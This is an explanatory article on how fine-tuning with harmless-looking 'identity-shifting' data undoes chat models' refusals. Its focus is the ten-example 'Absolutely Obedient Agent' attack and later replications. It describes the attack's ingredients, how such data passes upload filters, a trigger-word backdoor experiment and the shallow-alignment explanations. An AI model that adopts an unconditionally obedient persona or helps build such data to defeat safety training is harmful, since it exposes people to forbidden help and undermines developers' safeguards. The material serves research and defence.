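# Fine-tuning data that gives a language model a new identity or unconditional obedience, and its effect on refusals

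## Refusals, fine-tuning and what counts as identity-shifting data

A chat model is a large language model that its developer has trained to answer questions and follow instructions. The developer also trains it to decline requests that the developer's rules forbid, such as a request for working malware. Declining such a request is called a refusal. Many developers let customers fine-tune the finished model, which means training it further on a smaller set of example conversations. Anyone can fine-tune a model whose weights are public.

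Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, as expected when the examples show it complying with harmful requests. The effect is harder to explain when the examples contain nothing harmful and only teach the model a new name, a new role or a duty to obey whoever is talking to it. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) named this kind of data "identity shifting" in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. After fine-tuning on ten such examples, two chat models answered most of the harmful requests in their tests.

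### How a chat model learns to refuse

A developer first trains a base model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) across a very large body of text. The base model can continue a document, but it does not consistently answer requests or refuse them. It learns to do both through later training on conversations. In the supervised stage of that training, the developer supplies requests with the answers the model should give, and the answer to a harmful request is a refusal.

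*Characterizing Model-Native Skills* (2026) describes a training set with two harmless requests for every harmful one. Each harmful request gets one of 20 stock refusals, picked at random so that the model does not learn only one wording. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) adds one-sentence harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones in form and often in vocabulary. Without them, the safety data would pair short task requests almost only with refusals, and a model could fit the data by refusing short requests in general. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) split each training refusal into the stock statement of refusal and the reason behind it. They found that the statement made models rely on superficial cues, and that training on the reasons alone led to fewer refusals of harmless requests at about the same level of safety.

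Later stages often train on answers the model produces. Preference optimisation takes two answers to the same request and makes the better one more likely and the worse one less likely. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

The Allen Institute for AI released a version of its open model family, Olmo 3, after each stage of training, which makes it possible to see what each stage contributes. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports tests of the smaller versions on SORRY-Bench, a collection of harmful requests. The base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of the requests. That fell to 3.0% after supervised training and was 3.9% after preference optimisation and reinforcement learning. Another branch, trained to reason at length, ended at 7.6%. Nearly all of the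 gain therefore came with the supervised examples, the same type of data that customers usually submit for fine-tuning.

In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) used three methods to train three models to refuse. They found that the training method, not only the data, changes how the network computes a refusal. No method met all their goals for a refusal mechanism, which were that it not depend on a few fragile components, that it preserve general ability and that it still respond to small corrective edits.

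OpenAI has moved away from training models to either comply or refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the training behind GPT-5. In the supervised stage, a reasoning model answers requests that include the written safety policy. The developers then remove the policy and train on the request, the reasoning and the answer. The model learns to choose between a full answer, a general answer that leaves out dangerous detail, and a refusal with a short reason and some alternatives. In the reinforcement stage, the reward is a helpfulness score multiplied by a safety score, each between 0 and 1, so a plainly unsafe answer earns nothing however helpful it is. A model trained this way may give a partial answer where an older one would have refused, which makes refusals harder to count.

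Developers and their customers also steer a model with a system prompt, text placed before a conversation that often gives the model an identity and describes how it should behave. A system prompt doesn't change the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and its influence ends once it is removed. Meta's default system prompt for Llama 2, for example, describes a helpful, respectful and honest assistant and rules out harmful or illegal content. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs*, suggest that using such a prompt during training builds the role into the model, so that a role assigned later can disturb it.

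### What fine-tuning changes

Each fine-tuning example has a system prompt, a user's message and the answer that the model should learn to give. Qi and colleagues write the training objective as

$$\min_{\Delta\theta} \; \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p\left(a_i \mid [s_i, u_i];\; \theta + \Delta\theta\right)$$

Here *m* is the number of examples and *i* indexes them. Each example has a system prompt *s*, a user message *u* and a target answer *a*. θ stands for the weights of the finished model, and Δθ for the change that fine-tuning makes to them. *p*(...) is the probability that the model with changed weights produces exactly the target answer, given the system prompt and message. The minus sign and the logarithm turn a low probability into a large penalty. An answer with probability 0.5 has a penalty of about 0.7, and one with probability 0.01 has a penalty of about 4.6. Minimizing the sum therefore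 makes the target answers as probable as possible.

This formula scores only the answer, so training teaches the model to respond to the system prompt and the user's message, but not to write them. The model therefore learns to produce a new name that appears in the answers, but if the name appears only in the prompt, it learns how to answer when that name is present.

The other feature of the formula is that it has no term for refusals, or for any request outside the *m* examples. If the change in weights that best fits a few friendly conversations also makes the model answer questions about explosives, the objective does not penalize the change. Whether the model keeps refusing depends on how the change affects its responses to requests outside the data, which has to be determined by experiment.

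A model's answer depends on its system prompt as well as its weights, so a careful test keeps the prompt fixed. Otherwise, the effect of a changed prompt could be mistaken for an effect of training. Qi and colleagues used the same system prompt to train the model and to test both the trained and original versions.

### The ingredients of identity-shifting data

Identity-shifting data consists of training examples with harmless content that teach a model a new name, role or self-description. It can have up to four ingredients:

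- a new name, which the model uses for itself in place of the one its developer chose;
- a new role, such as tutor, sea captain or agent;
- a declared duty to obey, where the answers state that the model will carry out every instruction and apply no principles of its own;
- a fixed affirmative opening, a phrase such as "Of course" with which every answer to a task begins.

The ten examples of Qi and colleagues have all four ingredients. A shared system prompt withdraws the old identity and introduces the "Absolutely Obedient Agent". In half of the examples, the user asks the model about itself and the model declares its obedience. In the other half, the user sets an everyday task, such as explaining gravity, and the model opens with the fixed phrase and then does the task. This identity is an obedient persona, meaning one defined by carrying out every instruction. Because the examples combine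 all four ingredients, the headline result can't show which of them weakened the model's refusals.

A dataset can contain some of these ingredients without the others. A bank that fine-tunes a model to introduce itself under the bank's brand gives it a new name and role, but probably doesn't want a declaration of obedience. A dataset in which every answer begins with "Sure" has the affirmative opening but no identity. Another dataset could teach a duty to obey while keeping the model's original name. Calling all of these "persona data" without saying which ingredients are present can lead readers to generalise wrongly from the ten-example case.

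Statements of identity in fine-tuning data can also reduce unsafe answers. Li and colleagues studied CRAFTSG, a set of about 26,000 questions and answers on Singapore generated by GPT-4. Roughly 15% of the answers contain reminders of what the model is, such as "as a language model", which the study calls "identity calibration". The researchers rewrote the answers as plain paragraphs and trained models on this version with and without the reminders. Llama-3 gave unsafe answers to 3.1% of harmful questions with the reminders and 39.3% without them. Removing the reminders raised Mistral's rate from 24.0% to 38.0%, and Qwen2's only from 4.3% to 5.8%.

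Self-description may not fully explain the striking difference for Llama-3. In CRAFTSG, the reminder usually comes with an apology or an "I can't", followed by a more general answer. The researchers included those apologies in the phrases they searched for when removing reminders, so they probably also removed many examples of mild refusal.

### Neighbouring kinds of data and prompts

Explicitly harmful data pairs harmful requests with answers that comply, so a model can learn the unwanted behaviour by imitating the examples. Identity-shifting data contains no such examples, and the original model would have answered its requests anyway.

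Ordinary task data, such as the general instruction collections Alpaca and Dolly, has neither harmful answers nor a new identity, but it can still weaken refusals. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, the share of harmful requests whose answers received the worst possible rating rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. To show that a persona does special damage, researchers therefore have to show that it weakens refusals more than ordinary fine-tuning does.

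Asking an unchanged model to play a role is different from fine-tuning it on identity-shifting data, although the words may be identical. Users have long asked chat models to pretend to be characters without rules, but such a request acts only through the prompt and leaves the model's refusal training intact. Qi and colleagues gave the obedience prompt from the ten-example study to the original GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2, and it was not enough to undo their refusals. The same prompt accompanied harmful answers on a large scale only after fine-tuning.

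The closest neighbour is the common practice of naming a role in the input of each training example. In a medical dataset that Li and colleagues used, every instruction reads "Answer the question truthfully, you are a medical professional", and the answer is simply medical text. They call this "role-play" and separate it from identity shifting on two grounds. The role appears only in the input, with the answer left as it was, whereas identity shifting also rewrites the answer so that the model asserts its new identity. And the role serves the task: a medical professional for medical questions, a tourist guide for questions about Singapore. (Other writers use "role-play" for training examples in which the model speaks as a character, and there the answers do change.)

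The training formula supports the first ground, since the model conditions on a role in the input and isn't trained to produce it, but this doesn't show that the practice is safe. Li and colleagues also tested harmful questions wrapped in adversarial text designed to defeat refusals. After training on the medical data, Llama-3 gave unsafe answers to 95.8% of these with the role sentence and 77.3% without it. For plain harmful questions the difference was small, 15.3% against 13.9%, and for Qwen2 it was reversed. Adding a tourist-guide role to the Singapore data with the reminders removed raised Llama-3's rate of unsafe answers to plain questions from 39.3% to 64.2%, but lowered Mistral's from 38.0% to 32.8%. An input role can therefore make unsafe answers much more common, but these results don't show how to predict when it will.

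### Harmful content, harmful effect, harmful intent

Calling training data "harmful" can mean that its content is harmful, that training on it makes a model behave harmfully, or that whoever submitted it meant harm. The content is visible in the file, but the effect appears only after training, and the intent is a fact about the submitter rather than the data.

Qi and colleagues sort fine-tuning data into explicitly harmful, implicitly harmful and benign, and class the obedient persona as implicitly harmful. The label describes the data's effect and design. The content is harmless in that the examples include no requests for forbidden help and no answers that provide it, though a reader may well feel uneasy when a model promises never to judge an instruction.

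The properties combine in more ways than a single scale from bad to good allows:

| Training data | Harmful content | Effect on refusals | Typical purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests with compliant answers | Yes | Large loss | Attack, or research on attacks |
| Harmful requests with refusals | In the requests only | Gain | Safety training |
| Obedient persona with everyday tasks | No | Large loss in the ten-example study | Attack, research, or a clumsy attempt at a compliant assistant |
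| General instruction data | No | Often a partial loss | Ordinary product work |

A filter that rejected every file containing a harmful request would also reject the files that teach models to refuse such requests.

A dataset's effect also depends on the model. Li and colleagues fine-tuned several models on OpenPlatypus, a collection of science, code and mathematics questions. Llama-3's share of unsafe answers to plain harmful questions fell from 4.4% to 3.7%, while Mistral's rose from 16.0% to 46.7%. Both models were trained on the same data, so nobody could have predicted the difference from the data alone.

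Intent is even harder to infer. Qi and colleagues treat malicious and innocent users as separate problems, but they also point out that an attacker could search ordinary datasets for the ones that damage refusals most. An attacker who did this might upload the same files as an honest customer.

### Measuring the loss of refusals

The harmfulness rate comes from Qi and colleagues, who wrote 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 categories that the usage policies of OpenAI and Meta prohibit. GPT-4 received the policy, the request, the model's answer and a scoring guide, and rated the answer from 1 (declines) to 5 (fully does what the user asked). The harmfulness rate is the share of requests whose answers score 5. An answer that contains prohibited content but does not fully comply scores 4 and does not count.

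The attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests that the model answers harmfully, by the study's own criterion. The refusal rate is the share of requests that the model declines. A vague, mistaken or deliberately partial answer is neither a refusal nor a successful attack, so the two rates are not exact opposites. The developers' report *Olmo 3* (2025) nevertheless defines "refusal accuracy" as the attack success rate inverted. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses a majority vote of three models to judge attack success and only one of those models to judge refusals.

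An attack's measured success rate can depend more on the judge than on the model. Qi and colleagues applied three judges to the same answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo after the longest training on the ten examples. The GPT-4 judge counted 87.3% as successful attacks, a search for refusal phrases counted 83.9%, and OpenAI's moderation tool, which looks mainly for toxic or explicit language, flagged 10.3%. Phrase matching also misjudges individual answers. One model, asked for an article linking vaccines to autism, wrote one explaining that there is no link, and the method counted this as a success for the attacker because it found no refusal phrase. Another model gave instructions for an attack on a website and added that such attacks are illegal, and the method counted the word "illegal" as a refusal. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) reports that such phrases are even less reliable for models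 that reason before answering. The GPT-4 judge agreed better with human raters, at 0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, once the scores were reduced to harmful or not.

The requests differ as well. After training on Alpaca, Llama 2 had a harmfulness rate of 16.1% on the 330 requests but an attack success rate of 5.2% on AdvBench, a public set of 520 requests scored by phrase matching. After training on 100 explicitly harmful examples, it scored 80.0% on the first measure and 95.6% on the second, so no constant factor converts one into the other. Some test sets also contain requests that break no rule. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found one that counted a request for tips on using adult dating apps as harmful.

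Measured success also depends on how many answers a study samples per request. Suppose a model answers a given request harmfully once in a hundred attempts. A study that samples 392 answers and counts the request as a success if any of them is harmful will almost certainly record a success, since 1 − 0.99³⁹² is about 0.98, while a study that samples one answer will almost certainly record a failure. Chouldechova and colleagues found exactly this mismatch in a published comparison of two attack methods.

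They also show how judge errors distort the result. If α is the true share of harmful answers, the share a study can expect to report is

$$\text{TPR} \cdot \alpha + \text{FPR} \cdot (1 - \alpha)$$

where TPR is the share of harmful answers that the judge catches and FPR the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. Take two models that both answer harmfully half the time, and a judge that is right on 80% of the answers from each. If it catches 76% and wrongly flags 16% for the first model, the reported rate is 46%. With 90% and 30% for the second, it is 60%. The models are equally unsafe, and the second looks much worse.

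Chouldechova and colleagues wrote about prompt attacks, not fine-tuning, but the same arithmetic applies to both. The most trustworthy figures compare one model before and after training, with the same requests, judge, system prompt and number of tries. Even then, the judge's errors can change, because fine-tuning alters the style of answers, and an affirmative opening alters the wording that phrase matching relies on. In the ten-example study, the GPT-4 judge, which scores the whole answer, gave a slightly higher figure than phrase matching did, so the change in wording alone cannot explain that result.

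## The ten-example experiment and how well it has held up

Qi and colleagues released their study in October 2023 and presented it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2024. They fine-tuned two chat models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which customers could fine-tune only through OpenAI's service, and the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2, whose weights are public. Both models are long out of date. The results don't describe any model in wide use today, but they matter as the origin of the subject and as a baseline for later tests.

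A company that fine-tunes models for its customers controls the training procedure and can screen the examples that customers upload, so an attacker who submits harmful questions with harmful answers may be caught. Qi and colleagues wanted examples that would pass this screening and still undo a model's refusals. The ten they wrote passed every filter they tried.

### Ten conversations

The ten training examples use two ideas from prompts that users had already written to get around refusals. Some of those prompts assign the model a character without rules. Others make it begin its answer with words of agreement, in the hope that it will go on to comply. Five of the examples are questions to the "Absolutely Obedient Agent" about itself, including whether it would ever quote a principle to refuse an instruction. The other five are everyday tasks, including a joke about cats and a pasta recipe.

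The ten examples vary even less than their number suggests. The five answers about identity contain only three different texts, two of which appear twice. The five task answers share the same opening, and some of what follows is very short (the joke about cats is one line). The model therefore mostly learns to write one declaration of obedience in slightly different words.

Qi and colleagues tested each model on their 330 harmful requests before and after training, always with the obedience prompt in front. Each request began by addressing the agent by its new name and telling it to execute an instruction, just like the everyday tasks in the training data. The models gave their most probable answer each time, which removes most of the chance variation between tries, and GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5.

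### The harmfulness rates

GPT-3.5 Turbo started with a harmfulness rate of 0%. It reached 7.3% (24 of the 330 requests) after three passes over the ten examples, 49.1% (162) after five and 87.3% (288) after ten. Llama 2 also started at 0% but rose much sooner, to 54.2% after three passes, 72.1% after five and 68.2% after ten. The drop between five and ten passes is only 13 requests and comes from single training runs, so it is weak evidence that longer training restores any refusals.

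The average scores add something that the rates hide. Since the harmfulness rate counts only answers that score 5, the two figures together give the average score of the rest. For a harmfulness rate *r* and an overall average *s*, that is

$$\frac{s - 5r}{1 - r}$$

After five passes through the training data, GPT-3.5 Turbo had a harmfulness rate of 0.491 and an average harmfulness score of 3.08, which means the answers not counted in the rate averaged about 1.2. Nearly all of those must have been outright refusals, so the model almost always either complied fully or refused. Llama 2 after three passes had a rate of 0.542 and an average score of 3.84, which puts the average for its remaining answers at about 2.5. Many of those were neither clean refusals nor full compliance, so the harmfulness rate understates how much fine-tuning had weakened Llama 2's refusals.

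Results were similar on AdvBench, which scores responses by phrase matching. Qi and colleagues measured attack success rates of 86.9% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 93.9% for Llama 2 after ten passes, up from 0% for both.

The trained models could still do useful work, although less well. On MT-Bench, a test of general ability scored from 1 to 10, GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 8.00 to 6.62 after ten passes over the persona data, about the level of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. Training on 100 explicitly harmful examples lowered the score less, to 7.46. General damage to the model is unlikely to explain the lost refusals, because an answer has to carry out the request properly to get a harmfulness score of 5, and a broken model would seldom manage that.

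The result also depends on how the training changes the model. The main runs on Llama 2 adjusted all of its weights. The researchers repeated them with three methods that train only a small number of added values. LoRA, which adds a small trainable correction to the existing weight matrices, gave a harmfulness rate of 67.3%, close to the rate from training all the weights. LLaMA-Adapter and prefix tuning leave the original weights unchanged and train extra vectors that the model processes alongside the conversation. The rate was 13.9% with LLaMA-Adapter and 0% with prefix tuning.

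Qi and colleagues conclude that all three methods suffer from similar safety problems. That fits the results for explicitly harmful data, which still produced rates of 67.6% and 42.4% with the last two methods, and for Alpaca, at about 25% for each. It does not fit the results for the persona data, because the ten examples had little or no effect with two of the three methods, even though the researchers had looked for the most damaging settings for each method.

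### Comparison with harmful and ordinary data

The same study fine-tuned both models on explicitly harmful examples and on Alpaca. The table compares those runs with the persona runs. Each cell gives the harmfulness rate before and after training.

| Training data | Passes | System prompt in training and testing | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten persona examples | 3 | Obedient agent | 0% → 7.3% | 0% → 54.2% |
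| Ten persona examples | 5 | Obedient agent | 0% → 49.1% | 0% → 72.1% |
| Ten persona examples | 10 | Obedient agent | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Ten explicitly harmful examples | 5 | Helpful assistant that always executes instructions | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| Alpaca, about 50,000 examples | 1 | Alpaca's standard prompt | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |

On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the harmful examples did far more damage than the persona examples after five passes each. After ten passes, the persona data reached 87.3%, close to the 88.8% that the harmful data reached after five. On Llama 2, the persona examples did more damage than the harmful ones at the same number of passes. The study therefore gives no general ranking of the two kinds of data, but it does show that ten harmless examples can do nearly as much damage as ten harmful ones, and on one model they did more.

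Each row uses the same prompt before and after training, but the prompt differs between kinds of data, so a difference in their results could come from the data, the prompt or both. The obedience prompt puts much more pressure on the model to comply than the Alpaca prompt does. A model trained on Alpaca might have given more harmful answers with the obedience prompt, but the study didn't test this.

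Despite the difference in passes, too little training cannot explain why Alpaca had a weaker effect than the ten examples. Ten passes over ten examples amount to 100 answers, while one pass over Alpaca covers about 50,000. More passes over Alpaca did not make it more damaging either. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate fell from 31.8% after one pass to 27.3% after three and 23.0% after five, and Llama 2's went from 16.1% to 16.7% and then 13.0%.

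Training settings can explain some of the gap in harmfulness between the Alpaca and persona runs, at least for Llama 2. The Alpaca run used the officially recommended settings, while the persona run used more forceful ones. When the researchers trained Llama 2 on Alpaca with more forceful settings, its harmfulness rate rose as high as 46.4%, which narrows the gap with the most harmful persona run from 56 percentage points to about 26. However, they had removed about 1,900 safety-related examples from Alpaca before training. The unedited dataset might have done less damage, which would make the gap wider.

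The study lacks a run that differs from the persona run only in the persona. Such a run would use ten plain tasks and answers, a neutral prompt, and the same settings and number of passes. If it had left refusals intact, the extra damage in the persona run would have to come from the identity, the declarations of obedience, the fixed opening or the prompt. Alpaca is a poor substitute because it differs in size, content, prompt and training settings.

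### What the obedience prompt does on its own

Qi and colleagues found that the obedience prompt does not undo refusals without the training. The 0% starting rates in the persona runs come from the original models under that same prompt. If a model complied fully with 1% of such requests, the chance of seeing no case among 330 would be under 4%. GPT-3.5 Turbo's average score was 1.00, so it declined practically everything.

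The original GPT-3.5 Turbo refused most reliably under the obedience prompt, which seems to have made it more likely to refuse. Its harmfulness rate was 1.8% under the milder prompt used with the harmful examples and 5.5% under Alpaca's. Qi and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have trained the model specifically against role-play prompts of this type, which users had been sharing for months. After ten passes over the persona data, the model fully complied in 87.3% of cases under the obedience prompt.

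The experiment doesn't show whether the training is enough without the obedience prompt, because the trained models always received both that prompt and the special form of address. It tested only the original models both with and without the prompt.

The missing result, whether the trained models still refuse under a neutral prompt, could go either way. They may also have lost refusals there, because fine-tuning changes weights that the model uses in every conversation, and the Alpaca runs show that training on one kind of request can affect answers to a very different kind. But training rewards the obedient answers only when the obedience prompt comes first, so the models may have learned to obey only when it is present.

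Another experiment in the same study shows that fine-tuning can make a model's refusals depend heavily on a cue. The researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on ordinary harmful requests paired with refusals, mixed with requests that ended in the same three arbitrary words and were paired with harmful answers. The resulting model had a harmfulness rate of 4.2% on plain requests and 63.3% on requests ending in the three words. The persona data is only partly comparable, because the training set in this experiment included refusals without the cue, which taught the model the contrast. The ten persona examples all carry the obedience prompt and contain no refusals, so nothing in them teaches the model to keep refusing when the prompt is absent.

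The gap hardly matters to an attacker, because someone who fine-tunes a model for an attack usually chooses its system prompt as well. It matters more to a company that trains a model on a persona and later rewrites the prompt. The gap also distinguishes a model that has lost its refusals in general, and answers harmful requests under any prompt, from one that has learned to follow an instruction it used to resist, and answers them only when the prompt names the obedient agent.

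### Later models and larger datasets

The original ten examples have not held up well. In *Attack via Overfitting*, Xie, Song and Luo (2025) trained ten models on a reshuffled copy of the set and measured an average attack success rate of about 32%, with about 11% on GPT-4o and 16% on GPT-4.1. On Llama 2, they found that reordering alone could cut the rate from 78% to as little as 8%. Their judge counts only answers with usable detail, so these figures may be lower than phrase matching would give. The effect of reordering is harder to attribute to the judge, since it appears within one model. A result this sensitive to the order of its examples needs many training runs to support it, and Qi and colleagues reported one figure for each condition.

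Most later evidence comes from a larger dataset that shares the persona but few of the original conversations. *Mitigating Fine-tuning based Jailbreak Attack with Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment* (2024) builds it from 100 harmless examples drawn at random from Alpaca, placing the obedience prompt before each one and rewriting each answer to begin with a declaration of obedience and a summary of the request. Every example is a task, and in none does the user ask the agent about itself. Because all 100 examples have the same form, their order should matter less than it does in a set with two distinct halves.

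With 100 examples, the effect is strong on newer open models. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) used such data to test a method of restoring refusals. They also trained the same models on explicitly harmful examples and on three ordinary datasets, which makes theirs the most useful comparison so far. A separate classifier judged whether the content of each answer was harmful. The table gives attack success rates before any attempt to restore refusals.

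| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1.5% | 23.6% | 12.1% |
| School mathematics problems | 7.6% | 29.4% | 14.5% |
| Database queries | 18.5% | 34.5% | 27.0% |
| Dialogue summaries | 30.9% | 45.2% | 33.9% |
| Obedient persona | 84.5% | 81.8% | 90.3% |
| 100 explicitly harmful examples | 95.5% | 98.5% | 98.8% |

On all three models, ordinary data weakens refusals somewhat, the obedient persona weakens them far more, and explicitly harmful data removes nearly all of them. The smallest gap between the persona data and the most damaging ordinary dataset is about 37 percentage points, on Mistral, so the extra damage from persona data that Qi and colleagues reported is not limited to two models from 2023. However, the ordinary datasets also differ from the persona data in other ways. They teach narrow tasks, such as turning a question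 into a database query, and their answers do not all begin with the same words.

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GradShield*, tested whether a small amount of persona data still does damage inside a larger file, as it might in a customer's upload. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on 100 persona examples mixed with 1,000 dialogue summaries, and the attack success rate rose from 0% to 75%. Across five runs with different random seeds, which change such things as the order of the examples, the standard deviation was 11.6 percentage points. Two runs could therefore easily differ by 20 points, which is another reason for caution about any result from a single run.

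The persona examples made up only about an eleventh of that mixture, but the ordinary examples probably caused little of the damage. When Hu and colleagues trained a model on benign data alone, its average harm score stayed near 1, the lowest value on the scale. This is closer to a comparison with and without the persona examples than anything in the 2023 study, although Hu and colleagues ran it for another purpose and do not describe the training as matched.

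Hu and colleagues also replaced the persona examples with explicitly harmful ones. One set of 100 raised the attack success rate to 98%, while another, drawn from Anthropic's collection of conversations with people trying to provoke bad behaviour, raised it only to 16%. The harmless persona examples raised the rate far more than this second set did. Part of that difference may come from the training, because the researchers used more passes and more forceful settings for the persona data than for either harmful set.

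Their scoring could also overstate the effect of the persona data. They measure attack success by phrase matching, so a model that promises absolute obedience and then produces nothing useful would count as a success. They also use GPT-4.1 to score answers, and they tell it to give 4 out of 5 to an answer that expresses willingness to obey unsafe instructions, even without any harmful detail. Persona training teaches models to make such statements. Zhang and colleagues' classifier checks whether the content is harmful, and it gave an even higher rate for the same model, 84.5%. The loss of refusals is therefore unlikely to be an artefact of scoring, though the 75% figure alone does not show how many answers were of any use to an attacker.

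Some tests named after the original attack measure something else. *Adaptive Defense against Harmful Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2025) puts an identity-shifting prompt in front of every example in its fine-tuning sets. Those sets already seem to contain explicitly harmful examples, and the proposed defence works by giving those examples less weight in training. Under an earlier defence called Booster, the harmful score ranged from 16.2 to 77.4 across four versions of the data. The harmful examples could fully account for these scores, so the scores are not evidence about persona data with harmless content.

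The evidence on commercial models is thinner. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) included the obedient persona among eight attacks they ran through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, on GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. They confirmed that each attack worked before using it to test an automated auditor. So two years after the original study, this data could still compromise a model fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. GPT-4.1, the newest OpenAI model in any of these tests, was released in April 2025, before GPT-5, which was trained to give partial, safe answers. A model trained that way might respond differently to the same data.

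Egler and colleagues also come closest to the condition that the 2023 experiment left out. They group the obedient persona with attacks that pair a system prompt with harmless examples in training, then use the same prompt to get harmful answers. They therefore tested with the prompt from the training data, and they warn that a test without the matching prompt, code or trigger will miss some of their eight attacks. This supports the view that the persona prompt matters even after training, but it doesn't prove it for this dataset. In some of the eight attacks, the model gives harmful answers only to requests written in a cipher, and a test in ordinary text would miss those.

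The defence studies also leave open whether the training damages refusals in general or only under the persona prompt. Hu and colleagues do not state whether their test questions came with the persona prompt. Zhang and colleagues report results with and without the trigger for a dataset that contains one, but give only one figure per model for the persona data. If these tests used a neutral prompt, the training had damaged refusals in general. If they used the persona prompt, the figures have the same limit as the original ones. Until a study reports results under both conditions, a company that checks a fine-tuned model should run its safety test with both the system prompt from the training file and a neutral one.

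## Explanations that need no new identity: opening words, repetition and forgetting

The ten persona examples might undo refusals without giving the model a new identity. Besides the name and the promises of obedience, they teach the model to open with words of agreement, repeat a few sentences many times, and move its weights away from where safety training left them. Researchers have proposed a separate explanation based on each of these three features. If one is right, the persona is incidental, and harmless data without a persona could do the same damage.

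The explanations are compatible. A model could stop refusing because it has learned to open with compliance, without forgetting how to refuse, and repetition could explain why so few examples are enough. But the explanations have different implications for what a developer would have to remove from the data to make it safe.

### Refusal in the first few words

A language model writes an answer one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it, so an answer that starts with "I cannot" will usually go on to refuse, and one that starts with "Of course" will usually go on to help. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer and leaves the later ones close to what the base model would write. If so, training a model to start its answers compliantly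 would be enough to undo refusals, with or without a persona.

The argument starts from the probability of a whole answer. For a request *x* and a harmful answer with tokens *h*₁ to *h*ₙ,

$$p(h \mid x) = p(h_1 \mid x) \cdot p(h_2, \dots, h_n \mid x, h_1)$$

Safety training has to make the left side small, and it can do so by shrinking only the first factor, the probability of the opening token. The second factor could stay at 1, meaning the model would always finish a harmful answer once it had started one.

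An invented example shows how much can depend on the opening. Suppose a model refuses 99% of the time after a refusing start and 10% of the time after a compliant one. If *c* is the chance of a compliant start, the overall refusal rate is

$$0.99\,(1 - c) + 0.10\,c$$

When *c* is 2%, the model refuses about 97% of harmful requests. Fine-tuning that raises *c* to 95% and changes nothing else cuts refusals to about 14%. If the model instead refused 97% of the time after a compliant start, the same fine-tuning would leave the refusal rate at about 97%.

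Real models' answers do depend heavily on their opening words. Llama 2 began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of its answers to the 330 harmful requests from the original study. Qi, Panda and colleagues then took the base version of Llama 2, which has had no safety training, and supplied the first words of its answers. Its harmfulness rate was 68.6% with no supplied words, 14.4% after "I apologize" and 2.1% after "I apologize, but I cannot". They also gave the chat version the first tokens of a harmful answer. Five tokens raised the attack success rate from near zero to 42.1%, and forty raised it to 57.0%.

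The researchers suggest that this weakness arises because refusal training does not teach the model to turn back once it has started to comply. People who write example answers for training do not begin with half a harmful answer and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that reliably opens with a refusal almost never produces a compliant opening that a grader could penalize.

Fine-tuning also changes the opening of an answer more than the rest. When Qi, Panda and colleagues trained Llama 2 on 100 explicitly harmful examples, the model's behaviour changed most on the first few tokens, and six weight updates raised the attack success rate from 1.5% to 87.9%. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) provides similar evidence for the persona data. It repeats the ten-example training on Llama 2 and prints the start of five answers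 to harmful requests, all of which begin with the fixed opening from the training data.

The same account could also explain why ordinary data weakens refusals. Chat models often open harmless answers with a stock phrase such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while the answers in many task datasets start directly. Training on these datasets strongly changes the first tokens, and Qi, Panda and colleagues suggest that this also disturbs the openings of refusals. On a set of dialogue summaries, Llama 2's attack success rate reached 22.1% after ten updates and 25.5% after more than 600, so most of the damage came in the first ten. Because this training removed a friendly opening instead of adding one, the account has to cover any strong change to the first tokens, including but not limited to affirmative openings.

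*Safety Offset Learning* (2026) reports a related result for harmless data with no persona. The reworded requests in this data made the model more likely to begin with a refusal than the original wording did, although it still answered them. Training on the data raised the success rate of attacks on a small Llama 3.2 model. This fits the idea that reducing even a slight tendency to open with a refusal can weaken refusals elsewhere.

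But the figures for Llama 2 suggest that the opening does not explain everything. Qi, Panda and colleagues also trained it on 100 examples in the format of the original ten, and its attack success rate rose to 79.5%. If the training had changed only the opening, this rate could be no higher than the original model's rate when all its answers are made to open in the same compliant way. The closest measurement of that is the 57.0% from the test with forty supplied tokens. The difference of 22.5 percentage points could come from the persona's particular opening, which may work better than the openings in that test, or from changes to what the model writes afterwards.

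Another of their experiments points to changes after the opening. They gave Llama 2 extra training on answers that start harmfully and then turn into refusals. The new model's attack success rate stayed below 5% even when it was given up to forty tokens of a harmful answer. If persona data changed only the opening, it should have had little effect on this model, as in the invented example with 97% refusals after a compliant start. But it raised the model's attack success rate to 53.9%. The persona examples contain complete compliant answers, so training on them may also have erased the newly learned habit of turning back to a refusal, which would be a change beyond the opening.

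The best evidence that the opening words matter for persona data comes from training that limits how far each token's probability can move. After persona training, Llama 2's attack success rate was 41.6% with a weak limit on every token and 8.1% with a stronger limit on the first five tokens. But this protection depended on starting the training slowly, and without the slow start the rate was 69.6%.

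### Repetition and the order of the examples

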